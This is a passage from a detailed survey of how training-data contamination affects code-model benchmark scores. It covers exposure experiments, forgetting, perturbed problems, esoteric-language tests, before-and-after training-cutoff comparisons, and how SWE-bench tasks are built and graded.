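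For each combination of model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. One adapter trained on the registry entries for half of the 1,024 tasks, and the other on the entries for the rest. As in counterfactual memorization, Singh measured the effect of exposure by taking the accuracy on each task with the adapter that saw its entry and subtracting the accuracy with the one that did not, then averaging over all the tasks. This compares each task with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel out, unlike in the comparison of seen and unseen problems by Riddell and colleagues.

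| Model | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +3.2 points | +7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.7 points | +4.3 points |

Without exposure, accuracy was about 25%, as expected from guessing among four options. The gains from exposure were nearly the same when Singh reworded the tasks. When Singh also changed the names of tables or data fields, gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained, so the models had learned something more flexible than the exact text of the question.

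The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the setup. Each entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats, and Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength, with different settings for each combination. The models only chose a value, which a fixed program inserted into finished code. The experiment is strong evidence that exposure can raise scores on executable tasks, but it does not measure how much ordinary contamination raises them when a model has to write the program.

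### How contamination fades

A model may train on a test question early and then on trillions of other tokens. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of this later training, using seven multiple-choice benchmarks and models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. It measures training length against a common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter.

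In a 124-million-parameter model trained for twice the guideline, 12 copies of a question in the training data raised accuracy on it by 18 points. The effect was undetectable in a model of the same size trained for 15 times the guideline. Many current models are trained well past the guideline, so a few stray copies may affect them less than short experiments suggest.

In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early and continued training on new text. After five times the guideline amount of training, even questions inserted 144 times no longer had an advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after a similar amount of further training.

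Models seem to need new data to forget test questions. When training continued on the same 100 million tokens, the effect of contamination leveled off above zero. Contamination also had a stronger lasting effect when copies of a question were spread evenly through training than when they were clustered at the beginning or the end. This is a concern for code benchmarks, because copies of HumanEval are scattered across GitHub.

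The pattern held for a larger model. Inserting four copies each of four benchmarks partway through OLMo-7B's training raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks a model's weights slightly with every update. The share of an early update that survives directly is:

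surviving share = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

Here γ is the learning rate at each of the n later steps and λ is the decay strength. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula implies. Bordt and colleagues applied it to published training settings and estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Contamination from later in training, including any in the fine-tuning data, could survive.

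### When fine-tuning brings it back

A contaminated model can score like an uncontaminated one until further training revives what it learned. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested this with code and mathematics in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued training models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the test problems from MBPP, a coding benchmark, among the first 2 billion. MBPP scores jumped when the models saw the problems, more sharply than scores on a mathematics benchmark did, and then fell back to about the level of an uncontaminated model.

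The researchers then trained both the contaminated and the clean models further on data that contained no test problems. Afterward, the contaminated models again scored more than 2 points higher on MBPP than the clean ones. With supervised fine-tuning, the advantage was limited to MBPP. With reinforcement learning based on unit tests, the contaminated models also did slightly better on HumanEval, which had not been in the added data.

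These differences are small given how few problems the benchmarks contain. The study's method gives a margin of error of about 6 points on MBPP's 500 test problems and closer to 10 on HumanEval's 164. No single gap is convincing, although gaps in the same direction across models and in both subjects provide some support. The difference between the two kinds of training on HumanEval is the weakest finding on code.

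Very heavy fine-tuning may have the opposite effect. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 on up to 100,000 examples of a code task, for 50 passes, eliminated the effect of earlier contamination. GPT-2 is old and small, and few developers would fine-tune for 50 passes. But Schaeffer and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where fine-tuning on separate training problems made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions. Light fine-tuning may reinforce the task format and so help a model retrieve the answers, while heavy fine-tuning overwrites them.

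### Which results cover code

The largest program-writing models in controlled experiments had 7 billion parameters for exposure during fine-tuning and 4 billion for exposure during pretraining. Singh tested a model with 31 billion parameters, but only on choosing a missing value. The studies of repeated copies, sampling temperature and solution length tested mathematics, using models of at most 344 million parameters, and the most detailed work on forgetting used multiple-choice questions.

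It is hard to extrapolate from these sizes to the leading code models. Larger models memorize more from the same number of copies, but they also usually train on far more new data, which can cause more forgetting.

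## How models do when a familiar problem is changed

Outside researchers cannot run contamination experiments on the leading models because they do not control the training, but they can change the test. A model that solves a known problem by recall should do worse on an altered version, while one that uses general skill should do about as well as before.

Whether a memorized solution still works depends on the kind of change. A surface change to the `parcel_fee` task might reword the request or rename `weight_kg`, and the old solution would still be correct. A change to the answer might set the fee by the kilo instead of the half-kilo, so a memorized copy would return wrong fees. A change to the rules would keep the tariff but require a language where familiar code no longer works.

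### Rewording and renaming

Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models of 7 to 33 billion parameters for memorization by making surface changes to tasks from 19 benchmarks. For tasks given as written descriptions, another language model paraphrased each description five times, and the researchers ordered the paraphrases by their distance from the original. For tasks that started from existing code, such as program repair, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones. The models answered each version three times.

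The measure is the largest single drop in performance between neighboring versions:

sensitivity(X) = max over j of [m(j) − m(j+1)]

m(j) is the model's average performance on version j of problem X, from the original (j = 0) to the most altered version (j = 5). Suppose a model scores 0.90 on the original and then 0.88, 0.86, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30. The largest drop between consecutive versions is from 0.86 to 0.36, so its sensitivity is 0.50. A model whose score falls evenly from 0.90 to 0.30 loses as much overall, but its sensitivity is only 0.12. The hypothesis is that recall fails abruptly once the prompt stops resembling the training text, while general skill declines gradually.

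| Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Describing what code does | below 0.3 |
| Writing code | 0.2–0.4 |
| Writing tests | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing bugs in Defects4J | 0.2–0.4 |
| Repairing bugs in other benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
| Finding vulnerabilities in CVEFixes | below 0.1 |
| Finding vulnerabilities in other benchmarks | 0.4–0.8 |

StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. The low values for Defects4J (bugs from real Java projects) and CVEFixes (patches for publicly listed security flaws) surprised Djiré and colleagues, because many people suspect that both benchmarks have leaked into training data. The researchers suggest that models may have generalized from this data instead of memorizing it.

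StarCoder's developers included APPS in its training data, which independently supports the APPS result. But they also included CodeContest, another set of competition problems. StarCoder's sensitivity was much higher on APPS than on CodeContest or the other code-writing benchmarks, so only one of the two known exposures showed up clearly in this measure.

High sensitivity can also have other causes. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect a gap in the model's knowledge, and they interpret the high values for writing tests as a sign that the task is hard. The sensitivity value alone can't distinguish these causes from memorization. The formula also takes the largest of five drops, so it counts random variation as sensitivity. If each answer were marked right or wrong, a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly, regardless of wording, would have an average sensitivity of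 about 0.5. The study's low sampling temperature reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Low sensitivity is even harder to interpret. Sensitivity is zero when a model fails every version of a problem, because its performance can't drop, and when it gives the same verdict on every program in a vulnerability test. A model can also recall memorized material after the wording changes, as in Singh's registry experiment. Djiré and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that seeing many copies of an item teaches a model to tolerate small changes to it, which would make memorization harder to detect in the most widely copied benchmarks. The low values for Defects4J and CVEFixes are therefore not good evidence that models haven't memorized them.

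A simpler test on HumanEval found that rewording had only small effects. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, introduced EvoEval, a set of benchmarks that GPT-4 generated by transforming HumanEval problems. Two of the benchmarks keep each task the same but reword its description, one making it longer and the other shorter. Among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, pass rates fell by a relative average of 3.4% on the longer descriptions and 4.0% on the shorter ones. Pass rates rose slightly for models without that fine-tuning. If the models were reciting HumanEval solutions, their recall mostly didn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

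### New requirements that make the old answer wrong

Other EvoEval benchmarks change what the program has to do. Across 51 models, pass rates on these benchmarks averaged 39.4% lower, in relative terms, than on HumanEval. Most of that drop came from problems designed to be harder, so it is weak evidence of recall. Pass rates fell by 58.7% on problems with extra requirements and by 78.1% on problems that combined two originals.

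The most informative set makes one small change to each problem, such as counting only lowercase vowels instead of all vowels. The changed problems are about as difficult as the 100 originals, but pass rates were 24.0% lower. A model would fail this way if it reproduced the original solution, or if it had learned to expect the more common version of a task and missed the change in the request. The models date from early 2024 or before, so the size of the drop is now mainly of historical interest.

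Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *ALGOBENCH*, tested newer models on problems changed so that the original algorithm no longer works. They started from 300 competition problems with known solutions. In one of these, the program must find the sums of many stretches of a fixed list, which it can do quickly by storing running totals. In the changed version, the list is updated between sums, so the running totals go out of date and the program needs a more elaborate data structure.

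A language model drafted 1,212 such variants, and 598 passed four checks:

1. The original solution had to fail on the new problem.
2. A new reference solution had to agree with a slow but reliable one on at least 1,000 small random inputs.
3. The new problem could not be a mere paraphrase of the old one.
4. The new reference solution had to run within set limits on time and memory.

On a sample of 52 problems, GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the originals but only 55.8% of the variants. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 86.5% to 56.5%. With so few problems, each variant score has a margin of error of about 13 points, but the drops are too large to be due to chance. When Song and colleagues asked the models to reason before writing code, GPT-5.4's score on the variants rose to 69.9% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose to 74.1%.

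The researchers also checked whether wrong answers reused the original algorithm. This was true of 19.2% of GPT-5.4's failures and 12.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's, so at least four in five failures had some other cause. Reuse was more common in GPT-4o, an older model. Among 400 of its failures that the researchers classified by hand, 42.3% reused the original algorithm, 21.8% used a method that was too slow, and 9.0% were ordinary bugs.

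Giving the models the source problem as an example had a mixed effect. GPT-5.4 then solved 70.7% of the variants, but the share of its failures that reused the old algorithm rose to 27.5%. Because the old problem was in the prompt, a model could follow it too closely without remembering any training data.

Even without the example, a model might choose running totals because they are a common technique, not because it memorized the solution to a particular problem. Its mistake would then be a failure to generalize far enough, not a case of recall.

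### Changing the rules of the language

A more radical test keeps the problem but changes the programming language. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it counts list positions from one instead of zero, so `prices[1]` is the first price, not the second. They asked GPT-4 and three other models to write ThonPy programs for HumanEval problems and to work out what given programs would return.

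Programming was one of 11 tasks in the study, and the models did consistently worse when the usual rules changed. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the new rule by asking them to pick items from simple lists. GPT-4 usually passed, so it had not just ignored the instruction. It could still revert to the usual rule, and occasional errors add up in a program. A model that mistakenly counted from zero instead of one 5% of the time would get about 40% of programs wrong if each had ten list operations (1 − 0.95^10).

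Another test from 2023, by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, swaps function names. If a program begins by exchanging `len` and `print`, for example, the programmer must call `print` to find the length of a list. Wu and colleagues cite this study as showing that GPT-3 and related models were fragile under such swaps. Both experiments suggest that models of that period relied heavily on the usual form of Python, but they do not show that the models had memorized particular programs.

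More recent tests use real languages that few people write. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short problems in five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed to be strange. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub has 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace.

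The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, with full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any language, and nearly all the problems they solved were in the easiest quarter. Three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. The highest score, 11.2%, came from running the model's code and showing it the result, for up to five attempts.

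The first version of *EsoLang-Bench* said in its abstract that high scores on standard benchmarks increasingly reflect memorization. The revised abstract omits this claim, and a later experiment by the same group gives good reason to doubt it. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested six models as agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times, save useful code for later problems, and make up to three submissions per problem.

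The table compares the two studies' results for the models that scored highest and lowest as agents. The figures without agent tools are the best from five prompting methods.

| Language | GPT-5.4 without agent tools | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 without agent tools | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
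| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 66.3%. GPT-5.4 scored so close to the maximum that this test can no longer measure improvement in newer models.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 largely by writing Python programs that generated code in the required language. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, but that program failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. Python let the model name memory cells and reuse pieces of code, while writing Brainfuck directly would have required it to track every position itself.

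When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved fell from 79 to 29, and the number Opus solved fell from 64 to 27. Both models still solved about a third of the problems, compared with 6.2% for GPT-5.4 in the earlier study. Being able to run and revise code therefore seems to have helped even without a generator, although the two studies differ in other ways.

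Working code helped the weaker agents more than advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems when given a written description of the strategy, but it solved 64 when given a small library of helper functions that contained no solutions to the test problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library.

The successful agents are unlikely to have been reciting Brainfuck solutions. They may have seen Brainfuck generators in training, and the problems, such as sorting numbers, are familiar. But their success did not depend on one memorized Python program, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with a generator in JavaScript and 79 with one in Rust. The agents generalized by applying familiar programming skills to an unfamiliar language.

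GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 score almost the same on LiveCodeBench (84.1% and 83.9%) but averaged 99.7% and 11.3% on the esoteric languages. Kimi's lower score on the esoteric languages might mean that recall explains part of its LiveCodeBench score, but it might also reflect a lack of skill at using tools over a long session. The models also ran in different agent software, though GPT-5.4 and Opus did about as well when the researchers moved them to Kimi's.

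### Are the changed problems just harder?

The main objection to all these tests is that a changed problem may be harder or less clear than the original. If so, even a model that had never seen the original would do worse on the new version. The drop that matters is the extra one:

effect of recall ≈ (drop for a model that saw the original) − (drop for a model that did not)

Song and colleagues came close to this comparison by grouping their source problems by year of publication, since a model has had more chance to train on older problems. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024. It solved 44.2% of the changed versions of the 2020 problems and 40.7% of the changed versions of the 2024 problems. The gap between original and changed problems shrank from 38.2 points to 23.1.

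The researchers say the gap measures how much performance can come from memorization, but it also includes any difficulty added by the changes. If GPT-4o had seen few of the 2024 problems, most of the 23.1 points would reflect difficulty, and only the other 15 or so would be due to recall. The older problems may also have been easier, although their changed versions were only 3.5 points easier for GPT-4o.

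Even the 15-point figure is a rough estimate. Song and colleagues fully verified GPT-4o's results on only 11 problems, where it solved 8 of the originals and 8 of the variants. Measuring a trend over five years would take far more problems.

Another way to answer the objection is to make the problem easier. Xia and colleagues split each of 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller ones. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the originals but solved both halves of only 37 of those 47. The researchers suggest that models may be recalling whole solutions without learning the ideas in them. But ordinary errors are enough to explain the difference. A model that solves each half 89% of the time will solve both only 79% of the time, which is GPT-4's result, and GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval as a whole was 82.3%.

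Wu and colleagues ran a more convincing control, though in arithmetic, by asking models to add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use much more, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ordinary arithmetic. Base 16 has six extra digits to keep track of, so its advantage over base 11 probably comes from familiarity rather than from being easier. The result shows that practice matters, but not whether the models learned a general method or memorized sums.

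The Python and JavaScript scores show that the problems used to test the esoteric languages were easy and clearly described, but Brainfuck is still plainly harder to write than Python. Sharma and Chopra reply that models can solve olympiad mathematics and do well in less common languages such as Rust, so difficulty alone should not push scores close to zero. This reply is weak because skill at mathematics differs from the ability to keep track of thousands of Brainfuck commands. The large gains from Python generators suggest that keeping track of the commands was much of the problem. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that establishing the cause would require a controlled experiment, for example with an invented language whose syntax stays equally complex while the amount of it in the training data varies.

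## Problems published before and after a model's training

Researchers can test for recall by comparing a model's pass rates on problems published before and after its training cutoff. Nobody had published solutions to the later problems when the model was trained, so if its pass rate is lower on them, recall may have raised its score on the earlier ones. The comparison needs only a cutoff date and dated problems, so outsiders can apply it to models whose training data is secret. Programming contests are a good source of problems because they publish new ones regularly and a computer can check the answers.

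### Early results

In March 2023, the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* with a much larger set of Codeforces problems, published between 2010 and June 2023. Of these, 6,738 came before GPT-4's stated training cutoff of September 2021 and 1,378 came after.

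The researchers reasoned that if GPT-4 was recalling solutions, it should do better on problems that appeared more often in its training data. They could not search that data, so they counted how often public GitHub repositories mentioned each problem. They then fitted a regression that controlled for the problem's difficulty rating. For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. If the logarithm is natural, a hundredfold increase in mentions would raise a pass rate of 50% to about 55%. For later problems, the increase was zero, with a 95% interval from −1.4% to 1.4%.

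The effect is small, but it is hard to explain why it disappears at the cutoff unless the model saw the older problems in training. If the effect arose only because people post easier problems more often, mentions on GitHub should predict success on later problems too. However, the intervals are probably too narrow, because the regression counts every test case as a separate trial and one program's cases tend to pass or fail together. A more direct check did not support memorization, since mentions on GitHub did not predict whether the model could produce a problem's title from its number, even for the older problems.

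Roberts and colleagues repeated the analysis on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, where the models had to give a final answer without writing code. For puzzles published before the cutoff, the association between mentions and correct answers was stronger than in the original analysis, at 47.8%. GPT-4 solved none of the roughly 70 later puzzles, so the study could not measure the association for those.

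*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a benchmark that grows as contests publish new problems. The 2024 version had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all from the contest sites LeetCode and AtCoder. On LeetCode problems, the pass rate of an open 33-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek fell from about 60% for those published in May 2023 to about zero for those published in September, the month DeepSeek released the model. GPT-4o's performance fell on LeetCode problems published from November 2023 onward. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

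Scores on AtCoder stayed roughly level over the same period, which suggests that the models were not worse at recent problems in general. Several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, showed no sharp change, so LeetCode's problems had probably not become much harder. Together these comparisons are good evidence that the DeepSeek model had trained on LeetCode solutions. Its drop is far too large to be due to chance, even with only about 18 LeetCode problems a month. Codestral's eight-point fall is less conclusive, because a modest rise in difficulty could explain it.

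### Allowing for harder problems

Contest organizers do not hold difficulty constant, so a drop in a model's score on problems published after its training cutoff may only mean that those problems are harder. Song and colleagues controlled for difficulty by using altered versions of each problem. With dated problems, researchers can control for it by comparing the model with a second one.

Suppose model A has a cutoff at the end of 2023. It solves 60% of the problems from the six months before that date and 45% of those from the six months after. Model B has a cutoff in 2025, later than all of these problems, so nothing about its exposure changes at the end of 2023. It solves 70% of the earlier group and 62% of the later one. B's fall of 8 points is an estimate of how much the extra difficulty costs, which leaves 7 points of A's fall to explain:

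effect of exposure ≈ (60 − 45) − (70 − 62) = 7 points

B may also recall some solutions, but this doesn't bias the estimate if it recalls both groups about equally. The subtraction assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points. If B were strong enough to solve 98% of the earlier problems and 96% of the later ones, the extra difficulty would lower its score by only 2 points, and the same calculation would attribute 13 points to exposure.

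In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied this correction to LiveCodeBench, which by then had 1,055 problems dated up to April 2025. They compared each model's pass rate on problems from the 160 days before its cutoff with its pass rate on problems from the 160 days after, about 200 problems on each side for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used published results and subtracted the average change in Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For four newer models, they ran the models themselves and used two other comparison models with 2025 cutoffs. The table shows how much further each model's pass rate fell than the comparison models' did.

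| Model | Stated cutoff | Extra drop (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | excludes zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | excludes zero |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

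GPT-4o's drop is the most reliable result. It stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points when the researchers varied the window from 100 to 300 days, and was 8.9 points when they compared problems with the same difficulty label. The same adjustment reduced Claude's drop to 7.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Neither model showed a significant drop at any of the other dates tested, as expected if exposure were the cause.

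None of the four newer models shows a clear effect. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, but its significant drops were in April and May 2024, not at its July cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie do not count it as a detection. GPT-5's result is the opposite of what recall would produce and is too large to be due to chance. By the formula, GPT-5's performance held up better on the later problems than the comparison models' did, although the paper's explanation describes the reverse. Either way, the models must have responded differently to the change in problems, so the correction failed. A similar mismatch could hide a real effect in another model, which makes the flat results for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 less informative.

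The 9-point figure for GPT-4o also applies only to problems published near its training cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie tried to estimate how much exposure had added to its score on all the earlier problems, the estimates ranged from −10.5 to 17.2 points depending on the curve they fitted.

Researchers tested the method on forecasting questions, such as whether an event would happen by a given date, instead of code. They planted answers in the training data of one of two otherwise matched models. The method found a drop at the right date, but the drop was about twice as large as the average benefit per leaked question. Part of the excess arose because most of the planted answers were "no", so the model learned to favor "no" and did worse on later questions where "yes" was more often correct. A drop at a cutoff can therefore include damage to later performance as well as recall of earlier answers.

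Forecasting results show that scores can also drop over time without any exposure to the answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five recent models only on questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, probably because their knowledge was less out of date for those questions. Contest problems rarely depend on recent events, so outdated knowledge should matter less for them, but it could affect tasks that use new versions of a library.

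### Rewriting the problems

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, tested whether the drop remains when the problems are rewritten. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and March 2024. It changed the names, setting and test values but kept the algorithm and intended difficulty. For example, a problem about matching round brackets became one about matching square brackets. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop.

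Zhang and colleagues explain the result by saying that rewriting stops a model from recognizing problems it trained on. If so, scores should have fallen on the older problems and stayed about the same on the newer ones. But o4-mini may also have made confusing statements clearer. That would help most with unfamiliar problems, since a model that remembers a solution needs a clear statement less, and the gap between older and newer problems would close because scores on the newer ones rose. The researchers present the result only as a chart, with no scores or significance test, and they did not test whether clarity explains it. They date o4-mini's cutoff to June 2024, after all 400 problems were published, so it may have known some of the solutions and worded its versions in ways that pointed toward them.

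GPT-4's part in the result is especially hard to interpret. According to Zhang and Stadie, the training cutoff for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 came before any of the LiveCodeBench problems were published, so recall of the problems cannot explain any decline in that version's scores over the period.

The study's other experiments favor the recall explanation, though for a different kind of task. Models tended to do worse after their cutoffs on fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, but not on multi-step questions that o4-mini wrote from the same body of papers. The researchers also selected 40 papers from the training data of OLMo 2 7B and used influence functions to rank 10,000 training documents. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the multi-step ones. But the answer to a fill-in-the-blank question is a phrase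 from the abstract, while the answer to a multi-step question may not appear in the paper in that form. A rewritten contest problem keeps its original solution, so recall could help with it in a way it could not with the multi-step questions.

The HumanEval tests by Xia and colleagues and Singh's registry experiment suggest that recall of code often survives rewording. But HumanEval is widely reproduced on GitHub, and Singh's models saw each entry dozens of times. A contest problem published a few months before a cutoff may appear only a few times in the training data, and a model's memory of it may be easier to disrupt. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Either way, as Zhang and colleagues point out, contamination can be present even when there is no drop.

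### Newer models and continually refreshed tests

Researchers have extended *LiveCodeBench*'s approach to other kinds of programming. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 322 contest problems in which the program must discover hidden information by sending a limited number of queries to a judge. The researchers plan to refresh the set twice a year. They looked for a sudden fall in the scores of six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found only gradual changes.

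Their method would have trouble detecting a drop. For each year, they averaged the pass rate on all problems from that year onward, instead of splitting the problems at each model's cutoff. Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems a year from 2021 to 2025, and a model solves 60% of those published before 2025 and 40% of the rest. Its averages for the five starting years would be 56%, 55%, 53%, 50% and 40%. A real drop of 20 points would look like a slow decline with a 10-point step at the end, and a cutoff in the middle of a year would blur the drop further.

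A score on problems from after the cutoff is informative even without a score on older problems to compare it with. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of bugs in LLVM, software that many programming languages use to produce machine code. They excluded bugs from before 2024 because models might have trained on the fixes, and they maintain a subset covering only the most recent year. When they tested models on this subset, it had 229 bugs, the oldest from late August 2024. Zhang and Stadie date GPT-5's cutoff to the end of September 2024, so almost all the fixes were too recent for GPT-5 to have memorized.

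With an agent designed for LLVM, GPT-5 produced patches that passed the tests for 51.5% of these bugs. An LLVM developer reviewed the patches and judged the fixes valid for 20.1% of the bugs. Since GPT-5 had not seen most of the original fixes, this is good evidence that it can sometimes generalize to new bugs in a large and difficult codebase. The result does not show whether GPT-5 would do better on bugs whose fixes it had seen. A one-year rolling window also protects against recall only for models with early enough cutoffs, because a model trained a year later could have seen every fix in the subset.

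SWE-rebench continually collects new tasks from ordinary software projects on GitHub. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) used it in *EvoOtter* to evaluate a system that reads a bug report and writes a test to reproduce the bug. The test must fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system succeeded on 66.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks and 75.3% of the tasks in TDD-Bench-Verified, which come from SWE-bench, an older collection of bug-fixing tasks.

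Recall of the older tasks could produce a 9-point gap, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks. Many of the SWE-rebench tasks may also have been public before Claude Opus 4.7's training cutoff of January 2026. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to split the SWE-rebench tasks at that date, measure how the model's score changes from the earlier tasks to the later ones, and compare that change with the change for a model with a later cutoff.

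Evidence from outside code suggests that a recent model can still benefit from exposure to answers in training. Zhang and Stadie found a significant drop in GPT-5.5's performance on forecasting questions at its December 2025 cutoff. They compared its forecasts with those that related models had made before the outcomes were known, which could not contain leaked answers.

### Why a missing drop is weak evidence

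A model can recall the solution to a problem published after its training cutoff if someone posed the same task earlier in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the CodeForces problems they checked had semantic duplicates in training data. If new contest problems repeat old ones that often, recall will raise scores on problems from both before and after the cutoff, and scores will not drop after it.

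Stated cutoffs are also imprecise. Jain and colleagues place GPT-4o's in November 2023, and Zhang and Stadie place it in October. Zhang and Stadie also treat DeepSeek-R1's cutoff as later than every LiveCodeBench problem, which cannot be right, because DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 and the problems continue until April. *Test of Time*, by Zhang and colleagues, dates R1's cutoff to October 2023, the same month Zhang and Stadie give for GPT-4o. R1's scores could therefore drop at the same point as GPT-4o's, and subtracting R1's drop would hide part of GPT-4o's. In practice this made little difference, since GPT-4o's effect was 9.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only comparison model.

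Even with an exact cutoff, a model's performance may not drop sharply. Solutions take time to spread across the web, so the training data may contain few copies of a problem published two weeks before the cutoff. Some newer material can also enter during later training, as Roberts and colleagues note happened with GPT-4. The effect of recall then fades over several months, which is much harder to distinguish from a rise in problem difficulty than a sharp drop would be.

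Zhang and Stadie prove a general version of this problem. A score combines what the model can do without leakage and what leakage adds, and performance without leakage may itself vary with a problem's date. No number of test results can separate the two without some outside reference. If a model solves 70% of the problems from before its cutoff, then judging from its scores alone, recall could have added anywhere from 0 to 70 points. The upper end is very implausible for a capable model, but ruling it out takes other evidence, such as a well-matched comparison model.

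Few problems have been published since the newest models' training cutoffs. Even with about 200 problems on each side of the cutoff, the intervals in the LiveCodeBench analysis extended roughly 7 points in each direction, and GPT-4o's 9-point effect was statistically significant only with windows of at least 160 days. At the same rate of publication, researchers would need contest problems through early July 2026 to detect an effect that large in a model with a cutoff at the end of January. By then, the developer may have released a successor trained on those problems.

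## Recall in the SWE-bench tests of bug fixing

SWE-bench is the best-known test of whether a code model can fix bugs in real software. Developers quote its scores when they release a model, and forecasters have used them to estimate how long a task a model can complete. Its most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, consists of old issues in popular projects, so almost any recent model could have trained on the fixes. Because all the problems are old, researchers can't compare results on problems from before and after a training cutoff, so they have looked for signs of recall in the models' output.

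### How a task is built and graded

Each SWE-bench task pairs a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a change that a programmer proposed to a project, and in these cases the project accepted it. The pull request supplies the gold patch, which is the original human-written fix, and the tests that came with it.

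As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. To solve the task, it must pass every test in two sets. The first set contains tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second contains tests that already pass and should still pass after the change, to check that it broke nothing else.

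Some tasks in the first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

A model that remembers the gold patch can write it out. Remembering one detail of the patch may also be enough, because programmers wrote the tests to check that particular change. If the patch added a function called `get_annotation`, the tests may import it by name, and an equally good fix that names the function `read_annotation` will fail.

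### Naming the file without seeing the code

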